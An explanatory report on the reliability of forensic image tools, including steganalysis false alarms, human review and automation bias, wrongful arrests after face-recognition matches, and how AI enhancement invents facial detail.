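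False alarms can also come from a mismatch between the images used to train the detector and those on the suspect's phone. If this mismatch raises the false-positive rate to 10%, 1,000 clean pictures will produce about 100 flags. Adding more pictures would only make the false result look more certain. Mallet and colleagues describe this kind of analysis as particularly sensitive to mismatch.

Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2023), in *Real-world actor-based image steganalysis via classifier inconsistency detection*, try to recognise mismatch by checking whether their classifiers contradict each other. They train one classifier to separate clean pictures from those with a hidden message, and another to separate pictures with one hidden message from those with two. Then they hide a message of their own in a copy of every picture in the suspect's collection. The copy should look like a picture with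 one message if the original was clean, and like a picture with two if the original already had one.

Both classifiers label each picture before and after this step, giving four answers. These can combine in 16 ways, but only two make sense, one for a clean picture and one for a picture carrying data. Any other combination means at least one answer is wrong. A final program then uses the results from the whole collection to label its owner innocent or guilty, or to give no answer if the mismatch is too great.

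Lerch-Hostalot and Megías report accuracy consistently above 80%, even with severe mismatch. That could help police decide which of several seized computers to examine first, but it is far too low to justify accusing anyone. If ten people in a group of 1,000 had hidden data, and the method correctly classified 80% of those with hidden data and 80% of those without, it would flag eight of the ten along with 198 people who had none.

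The method also assumes that all of a person's pictures come from the same source and that any data was hidden with a program the method was built to recognise. A typical phone holds its owner's photographs, screenshots, downloads and pictures from friends, so an examiner would have to sort them by source first. The label "guilty" is misleading because it means only that someone hid data, which people also do for lawful reasons, such as marking pictures to protect copyright.

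### What can confirm a flag

The European Union's UNCOVER project, which aimed to improve the tools that police use to find hidden data, helped to pay for Mallet and colleagues' review and both studies of rounding errors. After a tool flags a file, the examiner tries to work out which program hid the data, find the password and recover the message. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues point out that this work is expensive, so false alarms use up time that could go to real cases.

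Recovering a readable message is the best confirmation that a file contains hidden data. A 2010 case against Russian agents in the United States shows that this can be done without a statistical detector. According to the FBI's criminal complaint, investigators who searched a New Jersey home copied password-protected disks and photographed a piece of paper with a 27-character string on it. The string was the password to a program on the disks that hid data in images. FBI technicians used the program to extract readable text from ordinary-looking pictures.

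The recovered text has to be long enough to rule out an accident. A wrong password usually produces random characters, and the chance that 20 in a row are all ordinary letters, digits or punctuation is about 1 in 400 million. But if an examiner tried a million passwords on each of 500 flagged pictures, one such string would probably turn up by chance, though it would almost certainly be gibberish. A sentence that makes sense, or a working file, is much harder to explain as an accident.

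Finding data-hiding software on the suspect's device is weaker confirmation, because it shows only that the owner could have hidden data, and many of the detector's flags may still be false. But the examiner can use the software to hide test messages in clean pictures from the suspect's phone, then measure how often the detector flags the altered pictures and how often it flags the clean ones. This removes much of the uncertainty about how the camera and the hiding method affect the detector's accuracy.

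If police find an original copy of the picture in a backup or on a website, they can also compare the two files pixel by pixel. Changes of one brightness step scattered across the picture, like those in the eight-pixel example, would suggest hidden data, while an ordinary edit usually changes whole areas. But saving a JPEG again can also make small changes almost everywhere. The examiner should save the original again with the same program and settings, and check whether that produces the same differences. Even if it doesn't, any hidden data could be a harmless copyright mark.

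Without supporting evidence, a flag justifies further work on the file. Police can preserve the device, search it for a program that hides data, look for the original picture and try to extract a message. They shouldn't arrest someone because of a flag alone, and an examiner shouldn't tell a court that the picture contains a message. If every attempt at confirmation fails, the examiner's report should give the detector's false-positive rate on similar files and the number of pictures scanned, since one flag among 10,000 pictures is much weaker evidence than one among ten.

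## Whether people catch the software's mistakes

When steganalysis software flags a file, recovering a readable message can confirm that the flag was right. Manipulation detection rarely offers such a clear check, so police usually rely on a person to notice the software's mistakes. That person has to judge images well without help and keep to a correct judgement when the software disagrees. In tests, people's unaided accuracy has ranged from excellent to no better than guessing. Researchers know much less about how image examiners react when software gives a wrong result.

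### One investigator and six public tools

The best result for unaided judgement comes from Rettinger and colleagues at University College Dublin. In their study, two investigators with police experience of image analysis tested six free tools. Three of these, FaceOnLive, Bitmind and DecopyAI, are classifiers that return a verdict and a score. The other three, FotoForensics, Forensically and InVID & WeVerify, display possible traces of editing and leave the user to interpret them.

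All three trace tools offer error level analysis, which saves a JPEG again and maps how much each area changes. A pasted area may stand out, but a sharp edge or a bright colour may too.

The investigators used the trace tools on 100 images, 63 of them fake, and the classifiers on 150 others, 90 of them fake. Before anyone ran the classifiers, one investigator judged those 150 images by eye, with no aid except zooming in.

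| Tool or person | Fakes caught | Genuine images accepted | Likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | 83% | 70% | 2.8 |
| FotoForensics | 84% | 57% | 1.9 |
| InVID & WeVerify | 87% | 38% | 1.4 |
| FaceOnLive | 70% | 92% | 8.4 |
| Bitmind | 52% | 92% | 6.3 |
| DecopyAI | 48% | 93% | 7.2 |
| Investigator, by eye | 94% | 93% | 14 |

The investigator judged 94% of the images correctly and spent an average of 43 seconds on each. Useful clues included mismatched eyes, teeth without gaps, and weapons with missing parts. The investigator also caught at least nine of the ten HeyGen images, which all three classifiers missed.

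The trace tools' poor results are partly human errors, because an investigator read the maps and chose the label. Trained people using these tools rejected between 30% and 62% of genuine images, while the investigator working by eye rejected 7%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the two sets of images differed and about half of the genuine ones in the trace-tool set had harmless edits such as cropping. Still, a suspicious-looking map may lead a trained person to distrust a genuine photograph. InVID's documentation advises users to look for agreement among its maps, but in one case several maps highlighted the same part of an untouched picture because a bright object stood against a contrasting background. Forensically lets users adjust its sensitivity, and different settings often gave contradictory results for the same image.

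The 94% is less impressive than it looks. It comes from one person, as a later conference abstract by Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) confirms. Allowing for chance in which images were chosen, the plausible range is about 89% to 97%, but that range doesn't account for differences between investigators. Many of the fakes came from old generators, including StarGAN2 and SimSwap, both from 2020. The investigator could also have used image size as a clue, since 60% of the fakes were under 500 pixels on their longest side, compared with 20% of the genuine images.

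The 150 images also included no ordinary edits like the removal of vehicles from the shopfront photograph, so the test doesn't show whether the investigator would have noticed one. Most of the test images were fake, but if the same investigator checked 1,000 pictures of which only ten were fake, at the same error rates, they would correctly detect about nine fakes and wrongly call about 66 genuine pictures fake.

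### Why people rejected genuine receipts

*Can You Trust What You See?* tested 136 adults without forensic training, as well as AI models, on its evidence photographs. Each person judged ten genuine and ten generated photographs, shown at a small size without zooming. Participants answered "unsure" 5% of the time. When those answers are excluded, they identified 65% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 36% of the genuine photographs.

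Participants rejected at least 27.5% of the genuine photographs in all ten categories, with the highest rate, 51%, for receipts. People who wrongly rejected a receipt often pointed to creases, warping or badly aligned text, which are normal on cheap thermal paper. Telling reviewers to look harder for flaws could therefore make them reject even more genuine receipts. The study recommends teaching them what ordinary imperfections look like.

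Taking longer didn't help either. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72% of the time and the slowest fifth 61%, probably because people spent longer on pictures they couldn't resolve. People's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy, which rose from about 30% near the bottom of the confidence scale to 82% at the top. GPT-5.1, one of the AI models in the study, was right only 29% of the time when it reported the highest confidence. A reviewer's doubts may therefore deserve more weight than the software's reported confidence.

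### Specialists and students on compressed video

Video was even harder to judge. Liu and colleagues asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 clips from their collection, 12 of them fake. The students were right 55% of the time and the specialists 52%. Calling every clip fake would have scored 54.5%.

The specialists caught fewer fakes than the students but accepted more genuine clips. They seem to have been more reluctant to call a clip fake, but no better at telling real from fake. They did worst on real videos that AI had extended with new footage, where they were right only 29% of the time.

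However, the specialists were graduate students and industry researchers, who may know how to build an AI model but not how to examine evidence. The sample was also tiny. Besides compressing the clips, Liu and colleagues had made them harder for human viewers to judge by changing the speed of 40% and cropping 30% to remove the edges, where generated videos often have visible faults. An examiner with the original file would have more information.

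### Why the results differ so much

| Who judged | What they judged | Fakes caught | Genuine items rejected | Likelihood ratio of "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One police investigator | Faces and crime scenes, many from older generators | 94% | 7% | 14 |
| 136 lay people | Evidence photographs, recent generators | 65% | 36% | 1.8 |
| 212 students | Compressed video clips | 46% | 34% | 1.4 |
| 13 AI specialists | The same clips | 33% | 25% | 1.3 |

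Much of the gap between the investigator and the lay people may come from the fakes themselves rather than the investigator's training. In the evidence study, the same lay people under the same conditions caught 93% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus, about the same share as the investigator, but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The investigator might have done about as badly with fakes that were as hard to spot.

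Training is a better explanation for the investigator's low rate of false accusations, because lay people rejected genuine photographs five times as often. But the investigator could zoom in and mostly judged faces, which may be easier to assess than cracked screens and crumpled receipts. A study would need to give investigators and lay people the same pictures under the same conditions to separate these explanations.

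I expect that a trained examiner with a good copy would catch many careless fakes, but that nobody would catch the best ones by eye. Poor image quality limits everyone, because training can't restore detail that compression has removed.

### What changes when people see the software's answer

None of these tests shows whether people correct software in practice, because nobody saw the software's answer before judging. Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's result more weight than it deserves. A reviewer with this bias may accept a mistaken flag or stop looking for faults in a picture the software has passed.

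The Dublin figures show how much accuracy could fall if investigators defer to the software. FaceOnLive and the investigator disagreed about roughly 35 of the 150 images. The published percentages imply that the investigator was right in about 29 of these cases and FaceOnLive in about six. If the investigator had seen FaceOnLive's answers first and given way in a random half of the disagreements, accuracy would have fallen from 94% to about 86%. If the investigator had always given way, it would have fallen to 79%. How often a reviewer agrees with the software is therefore a poor measure of review quality, because an investigator who always gave way would score highest.

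Confidence scores could make the problem worse. DecopyAI's average score was 94% for the genuine images it wrongly flagged and 88% for the fakes it correctly flagged, although the first average covers only four images. It gave the ten HeyGen fakes an average fake probability of 0.05%, so a reviewer who accepted the software's verdict whenever the score was near 0% or 100% would have judged them all genuine.

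In 2022 Matthew Groh and colleagues published an experiment in which members of the public judged whether a video was a deepfake, then saw a detector's prediction and could change their answer. On average, people who saw the prediction were more accurate than either people or the detector alone. But wrong predictions often made them less accurate, so they did not reliably catch the detector's mistakes.

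The order in which fingerprint software ranks possible matches can influence even experienced examiners. In 2012, Itiel Dror and colleagues changed the position of the true match in lists that 23 examiners received as part of their normal casework. Examiners were more likely to wrongly identify a print as a match when it was near the top of the list, sometimes even when the true match was further down.

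Information about the case can also influence an examiner, an effect called contextual bias. In an earlier experiment, Dror and two colleagues showed five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that each had declared a match years before. They told the experts the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification. Three of the five now said the prints didn't match, and one could no longer decide.

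Examiners of digital evidence can be influenced in the same way. In a study published in 2021, Nina Sunde and Dror gave 53 digital forensic examiners the same computer evidence with different background stories. Examiners whose story suggested innocence reported the fewest incriminating traces. These experiments don't show how strongly a manipulation detector's score would affect an image examiner, but they give little reason to assume that training prevents such influence.

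### Blind review

In the simplest kind of blind review, the examiner records an opinion before seeing the software's score. The examiner can change the opinion afterwards, but the record shows the original and what prompted the change.

This order keeps most of the benefit of the software. FaceOnLive was right on six of the nine images the investigator got wrong, so ignoring its answers would have lost useful information. This order also makes agreement stronger evidence. In the Dublin test, the investigator and the classifiers judged the images independently, and when the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time.

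Rettinger and colleagues recommend escalating images on which the examiner and the software disagree. With FaceOnLive, a second examiner would have to review nearly a quarter of the images, which could be expensive in a large case. Escalation also wouldn't catch images that both the examiner and the software get wrong. There were about three of those in the Dublin test, but in *Can You Trust What You See?* most people and most of the AI models were wrong about the same 15% of the images.

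Police also have to choose which pictures a person reviews. FaceOnLive made 32 mistakes, 27 of them fakes that it passed as genuine. If people had reviewed only the pictures it flagged, they could have corrected at most five of those mistakes. The AI models in the evidence study never flagged a genuine photograph, so people reviewing their flags could only have added errors. For software like this, people's time is better spent on pictures it has passed, starting with those that matter most to the case.

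A laboratory could measure the effect of blind review with files whose history it knows. It might mix 100 pictures that its detector gets wrong, half of them genuine and half fake, with several hundred the detector gets right. Some examiners would see the detector's score first, and others would see it only after recording an opinion. The share of the 100 mistakes that each group corrected would show how well review works at that laboratory and how much the order matters.

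### The case of Raffaela Spone

People can also be confidently wrong about a video without relying on a detector. In 2020 Raffaela Spone, a Pennsylvania mother, anonymously sent parents and coaches pictures and videos that appeared to show girls from her daughter's cheerleading gym drinking, vaping or nude. According to the appeal judgment, Chung (2025), in *Raffaella Spone v. Matthew Reiss*, one girl's mother told police that the images were deepfakes. Officer Matthew Reiss and a detective repeated this in a sworn statement to get a search warrant, and again to obtain charges. In March 2021 the district attorney, Matt Weintraub, announced at a press conference that the images were deepfakes, and news media around the world repeated the claim.

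Weintraub said that investigators had analysed the vaping video's metadata. But Reiss told the Daily Dot that the police had never obtained the original. They had only a phone recording of the video playing on another device, so the metadata could describe only that recording. Reiss said he could see with his "naked eye" that parts of the video didn't make sense.

Contextual bias may have contributed, since Reiss had already heard that the video was fake. That claim was weak evidence, because a teenager might deny an embarrassing video whether or not it was real. Chris Umé, who made a well-known series of Tom Cruise deepfakes, thought the video was genuine, according to Futurism.

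Weintraub withdrew the deepfake claim after a hearing in May 2021. He later said police were "unable to confirm the video evidence was falsified" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022). Prosecutors dropped the three cyber-harassment charges when the trial began in March 2022. The jury convicted Spone of harassment for sending the anonymous messages. By then it was clear nobody had doctored the images, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks cheerleading mom was found guilty of harassing her daughter’s rivals* (2022).

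Police Chief Magazine presents the case as an example of how difficult such investigations are, but some of the difficulty was avoidable. Police had seized Spone's phone and other devices in December 2020, almost three months before charging her. An examiner could have searched them for the source video, face-swapping software and unfinished versions. Making a convincing face swap at that time usually meant training a model on many pictures of the target, which could have left plenty of evidence on the devices. Police could also have asked the girls and the social media companies for the original posts.

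If no original had turned up, an examiner would probably have had to report an inconclusive result, because filming a screen destroys many traces of editing. A detector wouldn't have solved this unless somebody had tested it on videos filmed from a screen. But an inconclusive result would still have been useful, because it would have given Weintraub a reason not to publicly call the video a deepfake.

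Spone sued, saying the false claim had made her a target of worldwide abuse and that she had spent money on an expert to fight charges that prosecutors then dropped. Her lawyer conceded that the misconduct didn't appear intentional but argued that police had been reckless, according to Courthouse News' *Cheerleader's mom urges Third Circuit to make police pay for faulty case* (2025). In March 2025 the appeal judges upheld the dismissal of her lawsuit but let her seek permission to rewrite her claim about fabricated evidence. To win that claim, she would have to show that officers knew the deepfake claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, not just that they made an honest mistake by eye.

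## How face searches and enhanced images lead to the wrong person

A face search can lead police to put the wrong person's name to a genuine picture of the offender, unlike in the Spone case, where police had the right woman but mistook a genuine video for a fake.

### From a face to a list of candidates

Suppose a camera films a burglar and a detective submits a still as the probe image. The software must first find the face and eyes so that it can rotate and resize the face to a standard position and size. This can go wrong even with good photographs. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm used in the Police National Database, its staff re-examined 28 probe images that had given odd results. They found that the software couldn't find the eyes in some of the images, and that a small face in the background had caused a false match in others.

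A neural network then converts the face into a template, which usually contains hundreds of numbers. Developers train the network on several photographs of each person, adjusting it until pictures of the same person give similar numbers and pictures of different people don't. The numbers don't correspond to features an officer could check, such as the width of a nose.

Many systems compare two templates by multiplying each number in one by the number in the same position in the other, then adding up the results. This invented example uses templates of only three numbers.

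| Face | Template | Similarity to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.6, 0.0, 0.8 | |
| Person A | 0.8, 0.0, 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Person B | 0.0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Person C | 0.6, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.36 |

Person A's score is (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.0 × 0.0) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.96. With a threshold of 0.80, the search returns only person A. With no threshold, it lists all three people and ranks A first. The score would be the same whether A is the burglar or a stranger who looks like him.

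If the right person is in the gallery, good software almost always finds them. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches with no threshold. But if the offender isn't in the gallery, a search with no threshold still ranks somebody first, and that person is innocent. The officer reading the list usually doesn't know whether the offender is in the gallery.

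A trained operator then compares the candidates with the probe image. This is harder than comparing two random faces, because the software has picked the most similar faces out of millions. In a 2015 experiment by David White and colleagues, which used candidate lists from a passport system, people made mistakes on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

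### Why a bigger gallery produces more lookalikes

Each comparison with a stranger has a small chance, *p*, of scoring above the threshold. If a gallery holds pictures of *N* strangers and the comparisons are independent, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

In the laboratory's test, 2.7% of searches for people who weren't in the gallery produced a false match at a threshold of 0.80. The gallery held about 180,000 images, so the chance of a false match with any one image was roughly 1 in 6.6 million. The real database holds about 19 million images. At the same rate per image, a search would produce about three false matches on average, and the chance of at least one would be 94%. At a threshold of 0.85, the chance of at least one would rise from 0.2% with the test gallery to about 19% with the real database.

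The real rates are probably lower for good photographs, because the false matches in the test were concentrated in certain groups. White men, who are most of the people police arrest, had almost none at 0.80. But the calculation shows why a vendor's error rate means little unless the size of the gallery is also known.

A national gallery also includes people who live far from the crime. Several people across the country may look enough like the burglar to pass the threshold, even if nobody in the town does. A match with someone who lives hundreds of miles away should therefore make a detective more cautious, particularly for a local crime such as burglary.

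### When a witness picks the lookalike

A witness who picks the matched person from a line-up may be responding to the same resemblance as the software. In the earlier line-up example, about five witnesses in 100 would pick an ordinary innocent suspect, but 15 might pick one the software had chosen for his resemblance to the offender. If 60 in 100 would pick the real offender, a witness's choice has a likelihood ratio of 12 in the first case and only 4 in the second. The ratio would be close to 1 for an innocent suspect who looked almost exactly like the offender.

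Robert Dillon's case shows how a witness can seem to confirm a false match. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a girl at a McDonald's. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, a face search using grainy surveillance photographs gave Dillon a similarity score of 93%. A restaurant employee then picked his photograph from a line-up, and police got an arrest warrant.

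Dillon lived more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach and said he had never been there. Licence-plate cameras had not recorded his car near the crime. Prosecutors dropped the case after he sent them text messages showing that he had spent the day at work.

### Which threshold the British figures belong to

The government published the laboratory's test in December 2025, with a short public summary. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the police's "operational setting" the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the gallery. It doesn't say what the setting is. News reports and lawyers have mostly quoted different figures, false-positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Those rates are for a threshold of 0.80.

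| Threshold | Recall, everyone | False positives, white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Police cannot get 99% recall without also getting the unequal error rates. In the table, recall was only 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, so a threshold with recall over 99% must be about 0.80 or lower. The false-positive rates there would be about the same as the published ones or worse. The Home Office and police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use.

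At 0.90, the test produced no false positives, but recall was 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the test searched for only 401 volunteers, 60 of them Black women. The plausible range for the 9.9% figure is about 5% to 15%, and even 5% is far above the 0.1% for white women.

The laboratory also estimated who would appear at the top of the list when the offender isn't in the gallery. It used a threshold of 0.70 and assumed that the people police search for have the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people they arrest. Asian men would be 27% of the false top candidates, though they make up about 7% of those arrested, and white men would be 29%, though they make up 69% of those arrested.

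### What police lost at the higher threshold

When police chiefs briefly raised the threshold in 2024, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, the number returning a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained about the change, but whether they were right depends on how many of the lost possible matches were offenders.

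In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered recall by seven percentage points. If police searches behaved the same way, and 14% still returned a candidate at the higher threshold, a rough estimate is that the offender would have been in the gallery in only about 15% of searches. The other 41% of searches that returned someone at the lower threshold would have returned only innocent people.

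But police probe images are usually worse than the laboratory's. A blurred still of the right man might score 0.83, so a threshold of 0.90 would exclude him. The laboratory warns that scores change with image quality and that the threshold may need adjusting. Police could test this by repeating searches from solved cases at both thresholds and counting how often the convicted person dropped off the list. They could then use those results, rather than the number of leads, to choose a threshold.

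The public did not know about this argument at the time. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, met regularly with the Home Office and the police but learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### The replacement algorithm and the inspection

Cognitec released the tested version of its software in 2020 and has updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the new algorithm can search accurately at settings where its results don't differ significantly between demographic groups.

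The Home Office planned to try out the replacement in early 2026. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, published that year, described the national database that will use the replacement as still in development. In November 2026, police inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

UK police inspectors examined searches of stored images and found problems that a new algorithm won't fix. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators didn't know that a result is only intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others made too few enquiries. Some users submitted blurred probe images or pictures containing several faces. Police had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted,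 so the gallery includes people who shouldn't be in it.

Dillon's case also suggests that better software has limited value if police skip the later steps. The Florida system that matched him runs on Idemia algorithms too, though not necessarily the version Britain bought.

### Alvi Choudhury

By November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to police documents seen by Wilding and Boffey. On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary committed 100 miles from where he was at the time, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

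In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, Choudhury's solicitor, Gould, explains what went wrong. Thames Valley Police had a CCTV still of a burglar in Milton Keynes, and a search matched it to Choudhury's custody photograph. Choudhury lives in Southampton and has no convictions. His photograph was in the database because police had already wrongly arrested him once, more than four years before the burglary.

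Thames Valley asked Hampshire Police to arrest him. He spent almost ten hours in custody before officers came to interview him. When they saw him in person, they quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture.

Police did not carefully compare the burglar with Choudhury as he looked in 2026 before arresting him. An officer could have made that comparison, which later freed him, by visiting him or finding a recent photograph. Gould thinks the officers who reviewed the match noticed that both men looked Asian and missed clear differences between them. Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment, discrimination and breaches of his privacy and data protection rights.

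### Angela Lipps

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a bank fraud and had surveillance footage of a woman. Face-search software linked the footage to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. Investigators compared Lipps with the footage and decided that her facial features, body type and hairstyle matched, according to Tech Newsday's *Woman jailed after facial recognition links her to crimes she didn’t commit* (2026). Lipps says nobody contacted her before she was arrested.

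TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) describes a woman whom US marshals arrested at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children. A Tennessee jail held her without bail for nearly four months before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer then obtained bank records showing she had been more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes. She went free on Christmas Eve, having lost her home, car and pet.

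Investigators did not check Lipps's alibi before they asked for a warrant, although they were working on a bank fraud and could have sought the same bank records. Their visual comparison could not replace that check, because software had chosen Lipps for her resemblance to the woman in the footage. Similarities in body type and hairstyle added little, because millions of women share them.

In March 2026, Fargo's police chief admitted errors in the investigation and apologised to the community but not to Lipps, according to Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026). Lipps sued the city and a detective for $10 million in September. By early December, the city had asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

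### Kimberlee Williams

Kimberlee Williams lived in Oklahoma when face-search software linked her to bank frauds in Maryland. The OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration*, an AI-written entry in its incident database, states that authorities relied on the match without properly verifying it. Williams faced several felony charges and spent six months in jail.

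The missing check was verification of the match itself. The entry also reports that police didn't disclose the software's part in the case.

Both she and Lipps lived many hundreds of miles from the crimes and spent about six months in jail over a question that a few days of checking might have answered.

### How many people this has happened to

In June 2026, Biometric Update counted Dillon as the fifteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face match. More cases have come to light since. In September, Payne described the Florida father who lost $45,000.

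His case also shows one reason any count is incomplete. A judge had ordered officials to expunge the record of his arrest, which protects an innocent person but removes the evidence a researcher would need. Other people go uncounted because they accept plea deals or never learn that police ran a search. The count also leaves out anyone police questioned or briefly detained without arresting. In London, officers held the anti-knife campaigner Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a live camera wrongly flagged him, and he would not appear in an equivalent British count.

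Most of the known American cases involve Black people, though Dillon is white. The sample is too small and haphazard to show how much of this pattern comes from the software, whom police search for, or whose photographs are in the galleries.

### How AI enhancement invents a face

A search can also go wrong when someone changes the probe image. In 2019 Clare Garvie of Georgetown University reported that New York detectives with a poor picture of a beer thief had searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, because they thought the thief looked like him. AI enhancement can also replace a blurred face with a sharp one that belongs to no real person, without anyone noticing.

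Suppose a distant face is only 16 pixels wide and 16 high, or 256 pixels in total. An AI program enlarges it to 128 by 128, or 16,384 pixels. The program has to estimate at least 98% of the new pixel values because the camera never recorded them.

Developers usually train such a program by shrinking sharp photographs and rewarding it for restoring the originals. It learns what faces usually look like, but many different faces shrink to the same small picture. Four neighbouring pixels that each have a brightness of 100 have the same average as four with brightnesses of 60, 140, 60 and 140. The first group might be smooth skin and the second the edge of a scar. If the small picture stores only the average, the program can't recover the original pixels, so it fills in whatever was more common in its training photographs.

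In 2020 people tried a program called PULSE on a tiny picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a sharp picture of a white man. PULSE looks for a realistic face that shrinks to roughly the same pixels as the original. The white man's face met that test, so an enhanced face can match the original picture and still show the wrong person.

Some enhancement methods are much safer. Brightening a dark picture changes every pixel by a known rule. If a person stays still, an examiner can average 16 frames of video, which cuts random noise to about a quarter and uses only light the camera recorded. Neither method can supply detail that is missing from every frame.

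Invented detail is particularly dangerous in a face search because it can turn a failed search into a false lead. A badly blurred probe image may produce no candidate above the threshold, and police then know they have no lead. If they sharpen the image with AI first, the template describes the invented face, and a stranger in a gallery of 19 million may match that face well. The reviewer then sees two sharp, similar pictures.

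Running the enhancement several times, or with different programs, can reveal some of the details that the software added. If the nose changes from one version to the next, the recording didn't contain enough detail to determine its shape. Details that match across versions may still be wrong, because programs trained on similar photographs may fill them in the same way. It is safest to search with the original still and compare every candidate with it.

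### The Minneapolis officer and the Puloka video

In January 2026 a masked immigration officer shot and killed a woman, Renee Good, in Minneapolis. People online asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to remove the mask from a picture of him. The mask covered most of his face, so Grok had to invent the hidden part. The result looked like an ordinary photograph and spread quickly, along with a name. Strangers then accused at least two uninvolved men with that name, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune and a gun shop owner in Missouri.

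Blur leaves a rough outline of the features, but a mask hides the nose and mouth completely. Any nose and mouth that fitted the visible eyes and the shape of the head would have looked equally convincing. If an officer had used that picture as a probe image, the search could have returned real people who resembled the invented face.

A court had considered AI enhancement two years earlier in *Washington v. Puloka*. Prosecutors accused Joshua Puloka of killing three people in a 2021 shooting at a bar near Seattle, and he said he had acted in self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that a video editor had sharpened with Topaz Labs' AI software.

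The prosecution's expert found that each enhanced frame had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the software had to calculate at least 15 of every 16. The editor had experience in film production but no forensic training, and didn't know which videos the company had used to train its AI. In March 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced version, finding that forensic video analysts didn't generally accept the method. He was also concerned that the enhanced video would confuse the jury. The original video remained available as evidence.

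Although the ruling concerned what happened in a shooting and didn't involve a face search, its reasoning applies even more strongly to identifying faces. A jury might still follow a man's movements in a video with some texture added by software, but recognising him depends on small details, which the software is most likely to fabricate.

The defence offered the enhanced video in *Puloka*, so the ruling limited what the defendant could show the jury. An investigator who enhances a probe image gets no such scrutiny, because the image may never reach a court.

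### Detroit's rules

Detroit has gone further than most cities in trying to prevent wrongful arrests. In 2020, its police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after a face search and a line-up. The security contractor who picked him out had watched the shop's footage but had not witnessed the theft in person. Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024.

The settlement bars Detroit police from arresting anyone on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up. Officers can't hold a line-up unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the software's risks and to audit earlier cases in which police used a face search to get an arrest warrant.

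The rule on line-ups is the most valuable part because it guards against false confirmation before a witness sees the photograph. A witness who has picked a lookalike may later remember the lookalike's face as the offender's, and nobody can reliably undo that. Under Detroit's rules, police would have needed other evidence before showing Dillon's photograph to the restaurant employee.

Detroit police's face searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes*, another AI-written entry in the OECD's database. The settlement can't account for all of the drop, because it came after the 2023 starting point. Lawsuits over three wrongful arrests had already put the police under pressure.

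If the risk per search stayed the same, 91% fewer searches would mean about 91% fewer false leads. But the drop in searches doesn't show whether each remaining search is safer, or how many offenders police missed by searching less. Detroit would have to publish how many of its remaining searches led to an arrest and how many of those arrests proved wrong.

### Corroboration and alibi checks

A rule that police must corroborate a match works only if it defines corroboration. In Lipps's case, investigators could have said they corroborated the match by comparing her build and hair. Useful corroboration comes from evidence other than appearance, such as a fingerprint, records placing the suspect's phone near the crime, or stolen money in the suspect's account.

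Police can check a match by looking for evidence that the person committed the crime (corroboration) or that they couldn't have (an alibi check). An alibi check is often quicker. Suppose face searches match 100 people, of whom 60 are offenders and 40 are lookalikes. If work, bank and phone records clear 30 of the lookalikes, offenders make up 60 of the remaining 70 people, or 86%, up from 60%. The other ten lookalikes might have been at home alone and unable to prove it. Failing to find an alibi therefore adds little to the case against someone, and police would still need corroboration before an arrest.

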